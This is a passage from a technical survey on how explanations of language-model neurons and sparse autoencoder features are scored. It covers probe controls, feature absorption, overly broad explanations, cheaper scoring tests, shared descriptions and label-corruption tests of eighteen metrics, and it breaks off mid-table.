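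Correlating one fixed feature with one explanation involves no fitting, so meaningless labels should score about zero. But searching for the best feature is fitting. If 6,400 independent neurons have roughly normal activations, the best one will correlate at about 0.4 with random labels on 100 examples. Repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how much of a score comes from the search. Chen later applied a related idea to simulation scores, using baselines that ignore the explanation.

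The right control depends on which shortcut a researcher wants to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other. The probes' average AUROC was 0.284 higher than the control's in one model and 0.263 higher in another.

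*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for random word labels is one that only memorises, and because the task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had favoured scored 74.48% on the random labels, which made it look the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Since the labels depend on the word, they are easier to learn from a network that represents words clearly. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning that a probe may be fitting the labels itself, but it also partly reflects how the network represents words.

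### Probing with SAE features

If SAE features match human concepts, a few of them should make good probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks. For each task, the researchers selected the SAE features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, trained a classifier on them, and compared it with standard classifiers that use the model's full internal state. The SAE probes beat the standard classifiers on only 2.2% of the tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, SAE probes that could use each feature's maximum over the whole text won 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could use the whole text too.

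Later results are similar. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAE features matched ordinary probes at 92.21% but did not beat them. Some papers do report an advantage for SAE features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these findings need not conflict, because the studies use different features, classifiers and baselines.

The single features that Kantamneni and colleagues examined are more useful for judging explanations. One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 for spotting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. The explanation "mentions of living rooms" passes the English test but fails the French one, while "the English phrase 'living room'" would pass both.

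Another feature separated places in Italy from other places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues consider the explanation wrong. The probe result is good evidence that the feature responds to Italian places, but the dataset contains only places, so the result can't rule out that Italian surnames in scientific papers also activate the feature.

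Labels can be as faulty as a hand-written detector. A feature that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences counted as its mistakes were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature did better than a classifier trained on the full internal state.

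### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a kind of gap that is especially hard to see in overall scores. One feature in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B activated on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

The training penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains both. The SAE can activate one feature for each, at a strength of 1, or the "short" feature can point halfway between the two directions and activate at a strength of √2 while the "starts with S" feature stays off. Both reproduce the internal state exactly, but the second reduces the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues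 confirmed this with artificial data. The SAE recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but the gap appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

In Gemma, the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction as the main feature did. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature.

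Absorption affects a correlation only slightly, as an invented example shows. In a text of 100,000 tokens, 5,000 start with S, and the explanation "starts with S" marks exactly those. The feature is active only on S words, but it misses 250 of the 5,000 tokens because other features have absorbed ten of the words. In the "varied" column, the standard deviation of the active values is half their mean.

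| S tokens on which the feature is silent | F1 | *r*, equal strengths | *r*, varied strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5%: every occurrence of ten words | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 5%: scattered at random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 30%: every occurrence of many words | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Ordinary variation in strength lowers the correlation by 0.11, and the ten missing words lower it by only another 0.02. The score is the same whether the feature occasionally misses any S word or always misses the same ten. Random misses matter less to someone who uses the feature as an alarm, because a long text offers many more chances to detect the concept, whereas a systematic miss recurs every time the word appears. If the feature fired equally strongly on every token it detected, it would pass the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI used for its best explanations even if it missed 30%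 of its tokens.

Top-and-random sampling makes the gap even harder to find. An absorbed word doesn't activate the feature, so it can appear in the top examples only if it is near a word that does, and a few random excerpts will rarely include it. Breaking the results down by word would reveal the problem if the test includes the absorbed words.

Absorption differs from the splitting of the base64 feature. In one Gemma SAE, the concept "starts with L" had split into features for uppercase and lowercase L, and a sparse probe using both was clearly better than a probe using either alone. Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split when adding a feature to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. An absorbing feature may cover only one word, so adding it barely raises F1.

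To measure absorption, they therefore look for words that all the main features miss but a linear probe on the model's internal state gets right. They count a word as absorbed if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and points partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe gets right. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main feature is weakly active or several features share the effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

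The tests can be lenient. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a first letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A feature that is never active on words starting with other letters can pass even if it is inactive on almost three quarters of the words that start with its letter.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense and studies when an SAE replaces separate features for apples and pears with a single feature for fruit. Suppose *k* specific concepts are present at once, each with a squared length of α² beyond what they share, and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. Separate features give a penalty of λ*k* and no error, while the shared feature gives a penalty of λ and an error of α²*k*. The shared feature has the lower total when λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1). With only one specific concept present, as when the token is "short", its total is never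 lower. The formula therefore doesn't predict the gap that Chanin and colleagues found, in which the specific feature activates and the general one doesn't.

Researchers have had some success in reducing absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced it in two language models by disrupting which words occur together during training. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true concepts are known, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 despite relatively poor reconstruction. These SAEs must also reconstruct the internal state from smaller parts of their dictionary.

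A feature with a good explanation score can still have such gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that activate a feature and checked how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

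## Explanations that are too broad: the "stop" feature and shared descriptions

Some features respond to a word only in certain contexts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) discusses one that is active on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers all of the feature's active tokens, but it also matches "stop" in "bus stop" and "stop sign". According to Gao and colleagues, this explanation still gets a high simulation score. EleutherAI uses nearly the same example, with "don't" and "won't".

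For example, suppose a collection of 10 million tokens contains "stop" 2,000 times, 200 of them after "don't" or "won't", and the feature is active only on those 200, always at the same strength. The explanation then has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, and its Pearson correlation on the whole collection is 0.32. OpenAI's top-and-random test adds only 320 random tokens to its five strongly activating excerpts, so on average it includes 0.06 uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive. In 94% of tests there are none, so the explanation scores 1. A single false positive would lower the score only to 0.91.

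Gao and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. In the table, the explanation is always "the word 'stop'", while the feature becomes narrower.

| The feature is active on | Active tokens | Precision | *r* on all the text | Tests with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 200 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 94% |
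| "Don't stop" in song titles | 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 94% |

The explanation's precision falls tenfold from the second row to the third, but its test score hardly changes. A better explainer could write a narrower explanation, but the test barely rewards it. "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" also scores 1, and an explanation that is slightly too narrow loses points. If 60% of the active tokens follow "don't", the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" scores about 0.77 both in the test and on the whole collection. The test therefore usually ranks it below "the word 'stop'", although it is a much better predictor.

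Hard negatives like those of Bricken and colleagues would reveal this error. If each of the 20 contained one "stop" without "don't" or "won't", the broad explanation's score would fall from 1 to 0.76.

### Explanations made of text patterns

Measuring precision directly requires finding tokens that match the explanation, whether or not they activate the feature. Finding 20 random uses of "stop" in the invented collection would require running a simulator on about 100,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues considered this far too expensive with GPT-4, so they replaced the English explanations with patterns that a program can search for.

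Their method is an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G). It starts with up to 16 random texts that activate the feature. For each text, it finds the shortest string ending at the active token that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces each token in the string with a meaningless padding token. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. It also adds padding at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on a token's position in the text. For the "stop" feature, the method might produce the two patterns "don't stop" and "won't stop". It measures recall on another 16 activating texts.

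N2G's patterns for one feature that Gao and colleagues show had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half of the activations. For another feature, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Such low values don't prove that a feature has no simple explanation, because N2G can only express very simple patterns and can't express an explanation like "sarcastic remarks about food".

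The method also revealed a difference between two kinds of SAE for GPT-2 Small. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations on each token, whereas a standard ReLU SAE keeps every positive activation. With the same number of features and similar numbers active per token, the TopK SAE had more than 1.5 times the recall of the ReLU SAE and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. A test on only the strongest examples could have missed the difference because it would include few weak activations.

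Dictionaries with more features and fewer active at once were generally the easiest to describe with patterns. A larger dictionary therefore need not have features that are harder to explain, even though it makes overly broad explanations harder to detect. But very active features also did well, for the trivial reason that a pattern matching every token is often right about them. In an SAE with 2,048 features, of which 512 are active on each token, the average firing rate is 25%, so the pattern "any token" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 on average.

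Gao and colleagues also tried a measure that takes activation strength into account. They multiplied each feature's N2G predictions *s* by E[*sa*]/E[*s*²], the factor that minimises the squared error against the true activations *a*. They then replaced the SAE's activations with these scaled predictions, rebuilt GPT-2's internal state from them, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. This measure weights false positives and misses by how much they worsen text prediction, so no one has to decide how to weight precision against recall.

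### Four cheaper tests for English explanations

Paulo and colleagues kept English explanations but made the simulator's task easier. Their tests check only whether an explanation separates texts that activate a feature from texts that do not. The last two columns show each test's Spearman correlation with simulation scores (800 explanations) and with human ratings (81 explanations).

| Test | What it compares | False positives it can meet | Simulation | Humans |
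|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The explanation and a whole text | Random texts that happen to fit | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and the marked tokens in a text | Wrongly marked tokens that happen to fit | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | A text's probability with the explanation and with a dummy one | Random texts that the explanation makes more likely | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | A numerical summary of the explanation and one of the text | Random texts on a similar subject | 0.28 | 0.32 |

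In detection, a language model judges five shuffled texts at a time. It does not have to find the active token, so an explanation can score well by describing the right kind of text. With 100 activating and 100 random inactive texts of 32 tokens each, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would have an expected accuracy of 0.997, because only 0.6% of the inactive texts would contain the word. Random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in one context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them, a limitation that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

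Fuzzing tests whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. In EleutherAI's first version, the researchers took seven activating texts from each tenth of the activation range. They marked the active tokens in five and the same number of random inactive tokens in the other two. A wrong mark would usually fall on a word other than "stop", so the broad explanation would pass this test too. The language model was very bad at rejecting wrong marks, even though they were random. The marks can also contain cues to the answer. EleutherAI suggested replacing the surrounding words instead. Changing "don't stop" to "please stop" would switch the feature off but leave the broad explanation's prediction unchanged.

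Surprisal scoring uses a language model's probabilities instead of its answers. For a text *x* and an explanation *z*, it calculates

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*₀),

where *z*₀ is the dummy explanation "Various unrelated sentences." The explanation "the word 'stop'" makes any text containing "stop" more probable. The score is the AUROC of this difference, that is, how often it is higher for an activating text than for an inactive one.

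Embedding scoring uses a small language model with 400 million parameters to turn the explanation and each text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The prediction for each text is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the explanation's, and the score is again an AUROC. Embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing using Llama 70B.

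The cosine similarity here is the prediction for one text, which still has to be compared with whether the feature was active. It is computed from two lists that contain no activations, unlike the cosine similarity in the first section, which compared true and predicted activations and was itself the final score.

The difference matters when reading a 2026 experiment posted on an online forum, which tested three ways of writing explanations for 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its embedding score was the average cosine similarity to activating texts minus the average similarity to inactive ones, and the gaps were only 0.01 to 0.02. A gap of 0.01 can still separate the two groups well if the similarities vary little. If they follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.005, the gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, but with a standard deviation of 0.05 the AUROC is only 0.56.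 However, about 40% of the explanations had a negative gap, and the detection and fuzzing scores were also close to chance.

The experiment cannot show whether the explanations or the tests were at fault. One method generated its explanations from only the five strongest examples, and all three methods were tested on the next ten, some of which had little in common with the first five.

The four tests can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues report that one feature's explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The explanation fit the right words once they were marked, but was too vague about the sentences in which those words activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict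 which parts of the address were active.

Embedding scoring works poorly for explanations about grammar. A feature that responds to words such as "plus" had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43, since sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. Another explanation mentioned words for direction and movement. Its embedding score was 0.74 because most of the activating texts involved motion, but its simulation score was 0.04 because the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words.

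Fuzzing agrees best with human ratings, but this is weak evidence that it catches overly broad explanations. The human raters judged how well an explanation fit the texts they saw, and "the word 'stop'" fits every text that activates the "stop" feature.

### Negatives from similar features and similar texts

A better test of the explanation "the word 'stop'" needs texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. One way to find them is to look for other features with similar directions, which often respond to related things. Texts that activate a similar feature but not the original one can serve as negatives. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for features that are active together.

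Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared explanations' scores on two sets of inactive texts. For each of eight SAEs, trained on different language models, one model explained 100 random features. A second model tested each explanation on up to 50 activating texts, once against 50 random inactive texts and once against up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature was active. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the SAEs.

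| SAE trained on | Random negatives | Negatives from similar features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Across all eight SAEs, the scores fell from 0.72–0.83 to 0.64–0.71, an average drop of 0.115. When the two models exchanged roles, the average drop was 0.078. The choice of negatives also affected how the SAEs compared. With random negatives, the Gemma-2-9B SAE scored highest, 0.08 above the GPT-2 SAE, but with harder negatives the two were level.

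The lower scores measure how well an explanation separates a feature from its neighbours. They are no closer to performance on ordinary text, where most inactive tokens have nothing to do with the feature. A low score can also occur because the SAE has split one concept among several features, as with base64, rather than because the explanation is badly worded. A description of the concept will then match all of those features, and there may be no short phrase that separates them.

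Researchers can also search for similar texts directly. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) selected inactive sentences by their similarity to activating ones. They found that existing explanations tend to be too broad, and that testing with these sentences exposed biases in existing methods. This approach doesn't need the SAE to have a suitable neighbouring feature, but its results depend on how similarity is measured. A measure based on meaning might pair "don't stop" with "keep going", which doesn't contain the word "stop".

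A third option is to write the counterexamples. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help find counterexamples for features that supposedly respond to reasoning. It also inserted individual words into texts to test whether those words alone activated the features. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "wait" whether or not the writer is reconsidering a plan. "Please wait by the entrance" is a counterexample to the explanation "changing one's mind", because the feature is active but nobody changes their mind. A sentence about turning back from a blocked road tests for the opposite error, because it describes a change of plan without using "wait".

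Recent work still uses small tests that would rarely include such cases. Wang and colleagues' own interpretability score tests each explanation on four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens each. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that the explanation matches and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. This resembles F1 but uses specificity instead of precision, so it does not depend on how rare the feature is. If the four inactive texts are random, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect score in 91% of tests.

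### One description for 101 features

An accurate description can also fail to distinguish between features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed a public collection of 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. There were 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, but the experts' notes show that some of these were active in algebra, others in scientific writing or computer code, and some predicted a following "are" or "were".

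McCann measured how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking one of 722 features at random requires log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits of information. If *n* features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n* bits to identify the feature. The average over all features is

*H* = Σ (*nₐ*/722) log₂ *nₐ*,

where the sum covers all the labels and *nₐ* is the number of features with label *a*. The result was 2.85 bits, as much uncertainty as in a choice among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 bits, almost a third of the total.

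Part of this uncertainty is harmless, because a researcher normally knows which layer a feature comes from. But the 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of more than five features in each.

The collection also isn't a random sample of features. Nearly all of its most common labels concern singular and plural or gender, so it probably contains more similar features than usual. McCann expects features to share labels even more often when language models write them, but did not measure this. Exact matches could well be rarer, because the expert labels average only three words, while many of the explanations that Paulo and colleagues generated are whole sentences. Two long explanations can still mean the same thing in different words.

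Simulation, detection and fuzzing test one feature at a time, so they cannot reveal shared descriptions. McCann gives a short proof that two features with the same explanation must get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. Real features are rarely identical, and for some of them ordinary tests would reveal a problem. For example, "plural nouns" would do badly in detection for a feature that is active only in algebra, because most random texts contain plural nouns. Shared descriptions can go unnoticed when the features are nearly identical, or when the description concerns something as rare as "stop".

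McCann proposes discrimination scoring to measure the missing property. For a feature *f*, the method has three steps:

1. Find the *k* features that are most often active on the same texts as *f*, measured by IoU.
2. For each similar feature *g*, choose *m* pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates *f* but not *g*, and the other activates *g* but not *f*.
3. Have a language model read the explanation of *f* and estimate how likely each text is to activate it. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates *f* gets the higher estimate.

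Suppose *f* is the "stop" feature and *g* responds to bus stops. The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits both texts in every pair, so it would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would score close to 1. With *k* = 8 and *m* = 4, each feature has 32 pairs, so the method takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection judgement.

McCann defined this score but did not test it on real explanations. The score cannot be computed when one feature is a special case of another. If *g* were active on every "stop", no text could activate *f* but not *g*, so the researcher could not form any pairs. The formula also gives no credit for ties. A model that answers only yes or no would give both texts the same answer, so the shared explanation would score 0 instead of 0.5.

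McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This correction is too crude for choosing explanations, because a meaningless but unique label would keep its chance score of 0.5. Slightly rewording each copy of "plural nouns" would also remove the penalty without making the descriptions more informative.

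### Separate scores for separate errors

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid combining different errors into one number. Their method gives each description four scores:

- **Clarity** is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness** is high if natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more strongly than those that do not.
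- **Purity** is high if the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness** is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

To calculate purity, the researchers collect natural texts from different parts of the activation range, and a language model judges whether each expresses the concept. They then rank the texts from highest to lowest activation, and purity is the average precision of this ranking. The formula is the same as for AUPRC, but the roles are reversed, so the feature's activations rank the texts and the correct answers come from the description. For example, suppose the five texts in a ranking are about belts, shoes, belts, hats and gloves, in that order. Precision is 1 at the first belt text and 2/3 at the second, so the purity of "belt" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83.

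Precision here corresponds to what the earlier sections called recall, and a feature that also responds strongly to unrelated things has low purity.

High purity does not rule out false positives. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". The label scored high on purity and responsiveness, presumably because few of the sampled texts mentioned any other kind of belt. It scored low on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts usually writes about clothing. "The word 'stop'" would also score low on clarity, for the same reason. EleutherAI had earlier tried a similar test, in which a model wrote ten texts for each explanation, and found that for many explanations none of the texts activated the feature.

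Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated as |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that represent a concept with low activation. However, the printed formula counts ties as losses. If neither the generated texts nor the random ones activated an SAE feature, every comparison would be a tie, and a useless description would get a perfect 1. Counting ties as half, as AUROC normally does, would give 0.

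Discarding borderline texts can also hide errors. The language model rates each natural text as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed), and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, follows the same rule. In one set of ratings by GPT-4o, Puri and colleagues counted 24,766 texts rated 1 and 19,716 rated 2. Discarding the texts rated 1 removes more than half of those that express the concept at all, including many that might show where a vague description stops being accurate. One reason to discard them is that language models disagree most about these texts. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 93% of the texts rated 0 but only 45% of those rated 1.

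Puri and colleagues separately scored the clarity, responsiveness and purity of published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. The researchers suspect this is partly because the model that wrote the descriptions was trained in a way that favoured high simulation scores. Their own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

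## Eighteen metrics tested with deliberately wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often the 18 metrics in their framework go wrong on real networks. They took neurons with known explanations, damaged the explanations on purpose, and checked whether each metric scored the damaged versions lower. Only five metrics did so reliably. Pearson correlation was one of them, but it failed when they calculated it on a top-and-random sample instead of all the inputs.

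### Half the labels, or twice as many

Both tests start from a list of correct labels, with a 1 for every input that contains the concept and a 0 for every other input. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dogs" for the pet feature. The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad, such as "animals". If *k* of the *n* inputs have a 1, this test changes each 0 to a 1 with probability *k*/(*n* − *k*), which adds *k* wrong labels on average and so doubles the number of 1s.

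They rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and count a neuron as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

The more than 5,000 real neurons come from eight groups. Four groups consist of output neurons, whose correct label is known from the model's training. Two of these come from image classifiers (for ImageNet's object classes and Places365's scenes), and two come from GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, where each neuron predicts one of the 500 most common tokens. The neurons in another two groups detect 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. The last two groups consist of hidden neurons in image classifiers. These have no known correct label, so the researchers treated the class with the highest IoU as correct, which gives IoU and F1 an advantage.

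They also simulated idealised neurons, which are 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. They tested five concept frequencies, from almost half of all inputs down to one in 10,000, with 1,000 runs of 500,000 inputs at each.

The table gives the percentage of neurons on which the score fell, averaged over the eight groups or the five frequencies.

| Metric | Half deleted, real | Half deleted, idealised | Doubled, real | Doubled, idealised | Result |
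|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Pass |
| Cosine | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | Fail |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | Fail |
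| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | Fail |
| Spearman | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | Fail |

A metric can fall in about 50% of tests by chance. When labels are deleted at random on a real neuron, for example, precision rises about as often as it falls. Precision never falls on an idealised neuron, because it is 1 both before and after the deletion.

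Oikarinen and colleagues' project page gives the pass mark as 90% in each setting. Only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity pass by that stricter rule. Deleting half of the labels lowered F1 and IoU on only 57% of the Places365 model's output neurons, and AUPRC on 84%.

The likely cause is the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, which the researchers tuned separately for each metric on a few validation neurons. If the threshold is so high that only four of the 100 images of a place count as active, F1 rises when at least three of them happen to keep their labels, because the list of labels has shrunk by half while most of the correct matches remain. F1 would rise this way 31% of the time with four active images and half of the time with five.

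### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

The idealised neurons show how each metric depends on the concept's frequency. The next table gives the average fall in the score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Metric and test | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, doubled | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| F1, doubled | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
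| AUROC, doubled | 0.756 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| Accuracy, doubled | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Pearson, top-and-random, doubled | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Mean activation difference, half deleted | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Spearman, half deleted | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |

Every metric in the table works when the concept is common. As the concept becomes rarer, wrong labels still lower Pearson correlation and F1 substantially, but the drops in the other metrics shrink towards zero. The rescaling halves the drops in Pearson correlation, so the drop of 0.147 here corresponds to the fall from 1 to 0.71 for "animals" and "dogs" in the pet example.

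This is because, as the pet example showed, when a concept is rare, mistakes of any kind barely change accuracy, false positives barely change AUROC, and misses barely change the mean activation difference. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by 0.001, which is exactly the cut-off for success. Accuracy succeeded in 48% of the runs at this frequency.

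The published drops for AUROC look too large. AUROC should equal balanced accuracy for yes/no labels, but the drops in balanced accuracy are a third smaller. Both sets of drops still shrink in the same way.

Several metrics scored 60% because they succeeded at the three highest frequencies and failed at the two lowest. Adding even rarer concepts to the test would lower their scores. Recall is different because it doesn't count false positives at any frequency.

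AUROC also did worse on rare concepts when tested on real neurons. Every bird attribute occurs in at least 5% of the bird images, and AUROC succeeded on more than 90% of neurons in each test. Each ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images, and for the ImageNet model's output neurons, doubling the labels lowered AUROC only 30% of the time.

Spearman correlation fails both tests because most of the ranks belong to inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. The idealised results are weak evidence of this because of how the simulations seem to have handled ties. Real neurons provide stronger evidence, since their values are nearly all different. SAE features have exact zeros, so this finding may not apply to them.

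### The effect of top-and-random sampling

On real neurons, using 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 random ones lowered Pearson correlation's success rate in the Extra Labels Test from 99.9% to 60.3%. Even this lower average overstates the success rate for most groups. The rate was 93% and 94% for the two groups of bird attributes but 45% to 51% for the other six, about what chance would produce if the researchers drew a new sample for the damaged labels.

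A sample of 25 random inputs can reveal the damage only if it includes at least one wrong label, as with "animals" in the pet example. If a share *f* of all inputs have wrong labels, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁵, which closely matches the published success rates for idealised neurons.

| Share of inputs with a wrong label | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
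| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that this kind of sampling makes Pearson correlation behave more like recall. In their view, this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 values for explanations with very high simulation scores.

One remedy is to correct for the uneven sampling, as Oikarinen and colleagues later did with human raters. In vision, researchers can often avoid sampling. *LINE* (2026), a method for explaining vision neurons, calculates Pearson correlation over the whole validation set of ImageNet or Places365, with an image-and-text model as the simulator. Doing the same for text with a large language model would take far more computation.

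### Neurons whose concept is known

The second experiment tests whether a metric scores the correct explanation above real alternatives. The researchers paired every neuron with every concept in a list and scored all the pairs. With 1,000 ImageNet neurons and 1,000 classes, there are a million pairs, and one in 1,000 is correct. They ranked all the pairs by score and calculated the AUPRC of the ranking, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one. Random scores would give about 0.001.

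AUPRC therefore has two roles here. It is one of the metrics under test, and it also summarises how well each metric did.

The AUPRC is based on a single ranking of pairs from all neurons, so a metric must give scores that are comparable between neurons to do well. Suppose the correct explanation scores 0.9 for neuron A and 0.4 for neuron B, and a wrong explanation for A scores 0.6. The metric picks the right explanation for both neurons, but the wrong pair for A ranks above the correct pair for B, so the AUPRC is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

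The researchers repeated this in ten settings, some of which use the same model with different labels or concepts. The table shows the average and the results for two ImageNet settings, which are identical except that one includes 400 superclasses (broader categories) and their neurons.

| Metric | 1,000 classes | With 400 superclasses | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.877 |
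| Cosine | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
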